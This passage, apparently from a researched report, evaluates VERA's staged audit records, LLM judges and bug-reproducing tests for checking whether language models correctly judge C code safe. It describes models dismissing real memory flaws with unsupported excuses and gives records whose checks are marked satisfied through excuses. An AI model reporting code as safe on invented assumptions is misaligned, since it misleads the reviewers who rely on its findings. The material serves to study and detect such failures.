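| 4 | No step relies on code that can never run | Software | 44–91% |
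| 5 | The trace omits no operation on a variable it follows | Software | 59–71% |
| 6 | Each state change follows from an operation, in the right order | Software | 100% |
| 7 | Pointers to the same memory share their state changes | Model | 17–100% |
| 8 | The trace, the checks and the verdict agree | Software and model | 100% |

In the cache example, stage 1 finds the missing operations, stage 2 checks the claim that `unlink_item` releases `item`, and stage 6 rejects a change to "freed" that has no matching release.

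Stage 8 is the most directly relevant to dismissals. It would catch a record that marks use-after-free as identified and then gives the verdict "safe". It caught every inserted contradiction and raised false alarms on at most 2% of records with a different inserted error, but such contradictions are easy to insert and spot. If a model uses an excuse to mark the check as satisfied, the check and the verdict may not openly contradict each other.

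Much of the benefit comes from the record itself. A language model that audited the same records in the same eight stages, but without VERA's software, still caught 75% to 100% of the inserted contradictions. The software had a larger advantage where the auditor had to notice something missing or out of order. In stage 6, GPT-4.1 caught at most half of the errors, and none for use-after-free flaws.

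A judge that read each free-form explanation as a whole passed 86.8% of the cases in which VERA's software found errors. That figure probably overstates how much worse the judge did than VERA. It depends on VERA's findings being correct, and the models wrote free text for the judge but filled in records for VERA. Filling in a long record may itself cause contradictions. The paper's table of agreement between the methods also implies a lower rate, of at most 59% to 78% depending on the judge.

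### Where VERA is weak

Stage 2 matters most for excuses about code the model has not seen, such as Sonnet 5's claim that a kernel function always receives a valid argument. If the model records that claim as a fact, its "safe" verdict can follow logically from it, which leaves nothing for stage 8 to flag.

With GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3 as the judge, stage 2 caught only 20% to 55% of inserted assumptions. With Mistral Large 3, it caught 90% to 100% and raised false alarms on at most 12% of other records. Hu and colleagues consider detection unreliable here, which they attribute to the blurred line between supported and unsupported claims. Their results suggest that the choice of judge also matters a great deal, although an assumption inserted for a test may be easier to spot than one a model makes on its own.

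VERA labels a record as free of errors, as having minor or major errors, or as incomplete, but it doesn't correct verdicts either. Hu and colleagues suggest sending the errors back to the model, but they don't report testing whether this improves its verdicts. Because stage 8 flags safe functions about as often as vulnerable ones, a flag is a reason to check the code again but little evidence of whether the code has a bug.

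Five of the six models produced usable VERA records at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano failed on a quarter of its attempts. VERA would also need new fields for other kinds of defect. Its records track whether memory is allocated or freed, so they do not record the sizes that Devstral 2's case depends on.

### Running a test for a suspected bug

A test can settle whether a reported bug is real when more reasoning would only prolong the argument. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a blog post from a university institute, recommends that agents supply working code that demonstrates each flaw they report, because an invented flaw will not trigger and human reviewers would otherwise face a queue full of false alarms. The browser maker Mozilla had that problem in its first experiments, according to AI Engineer (2026). Models that could investigate their findings could separate real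 bugs from speculative ones that did not reproduce.

But a model has to find an input that triggers the bug before it can write the test. The table shows where models fail at this, using results that Bansal and colleagues report for models that knew a program was faulty. It gives the share of the 173 bugs for which a model's test met each requirement.

| Model | Input is valid | Input also exposes the bug | Expected output is also right |
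|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 92.5% | 57.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6% | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 86.4% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On average, models scored 22.6 points lower when they had to find an input that exposes the bug rather than just a valid one, but only another 2.5 points lower when they also had to get the output right. Asking a model to write tests therefore isn't enough to catch missed edge cases, since a model that can't find the input will write a test that passes. Software that tries many inputs or solves for them has to supply the ones the model misses.

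A test that doesn't expose the bug can also make a repair less likely to succeed. Bansal and colleagues had the models repair the same programs with and without a test that a model had written earlier. The repairs succeeded 47.6% of the time without a test and 45.9% with one. Bansal and colleagues explain that models anchor on tests that don't expose the bug, and repair the wrong thing.

A test that triggers a reported bug proves that the bug exists, but a passing test doesn't prove that it is absent. Some systems still accept a reported bug only after reproducing it. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), for example, a reported bug counts only if the surrounding software can reproduce it under a stated criterion for failure. This protects against false alarms but can cause real bugs to be missed. At the average rate above, a system that relied on the model's own tests and dropped every unconfirmed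 finding would lose about 39 of every 100 real bugs. It should list those findings as unresolved instead.

### When a violation does not crash

A test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that the run went wrong. A crash is the simplest oracle, but many violations don't cause one. If Devstral 2 had compiled and run the `memset` program in the ordinary way, it would probably have finished normally, and the test would have seemed to support the excuse. A memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which places forbidden zones around objects and reports any access to them, would have caught the extra byte.

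| Property | What an ordinary run may show | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Nothing unusual | A memory checker |
| Overflow | A wrong number, or nothing | Checks on signed arithmetic |
| Data races | Nothing unusual | A race detector and a run that performs the competing accesses |
| Reachability | A call to the error function | No extra tool |
| Termination | A program that is still running | A state that repeats |

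The bugs that Bansal and colleagues used produce wrong answers instead of crashes, so a test for them had to include the expected output. Some models found a valid input but predicted the wrong output, which produced a test that a correct program would fail too. The researchers could detect this because they had an accepted solution to compare against, which a programmer usually doesn't have. The five C properties avoid this problem because a tool can check them without information about what the program should calculate.

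Security testers can build an oracle into the system under test. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, recommends planting hard-to-guess secret strings in files, databases and admin pages that an attacker should not be able to read. If the agent returns one of the strings, it has found a real vulnerability, even if nothing crashed.

Termination is the hardest case, because a time limit doesn't distinguish a long run from an endless one. In the countdown by twos, the largest even starting value takes more than two billion passes to reach zero, while a run starting from 1 never reaches it. A test that stops after a billion passes gives the same result for both. A test that records the value of `x` can prove that the run from 1 never ends, because `x` eventually returns to 1 and the loop depends on nothing else.
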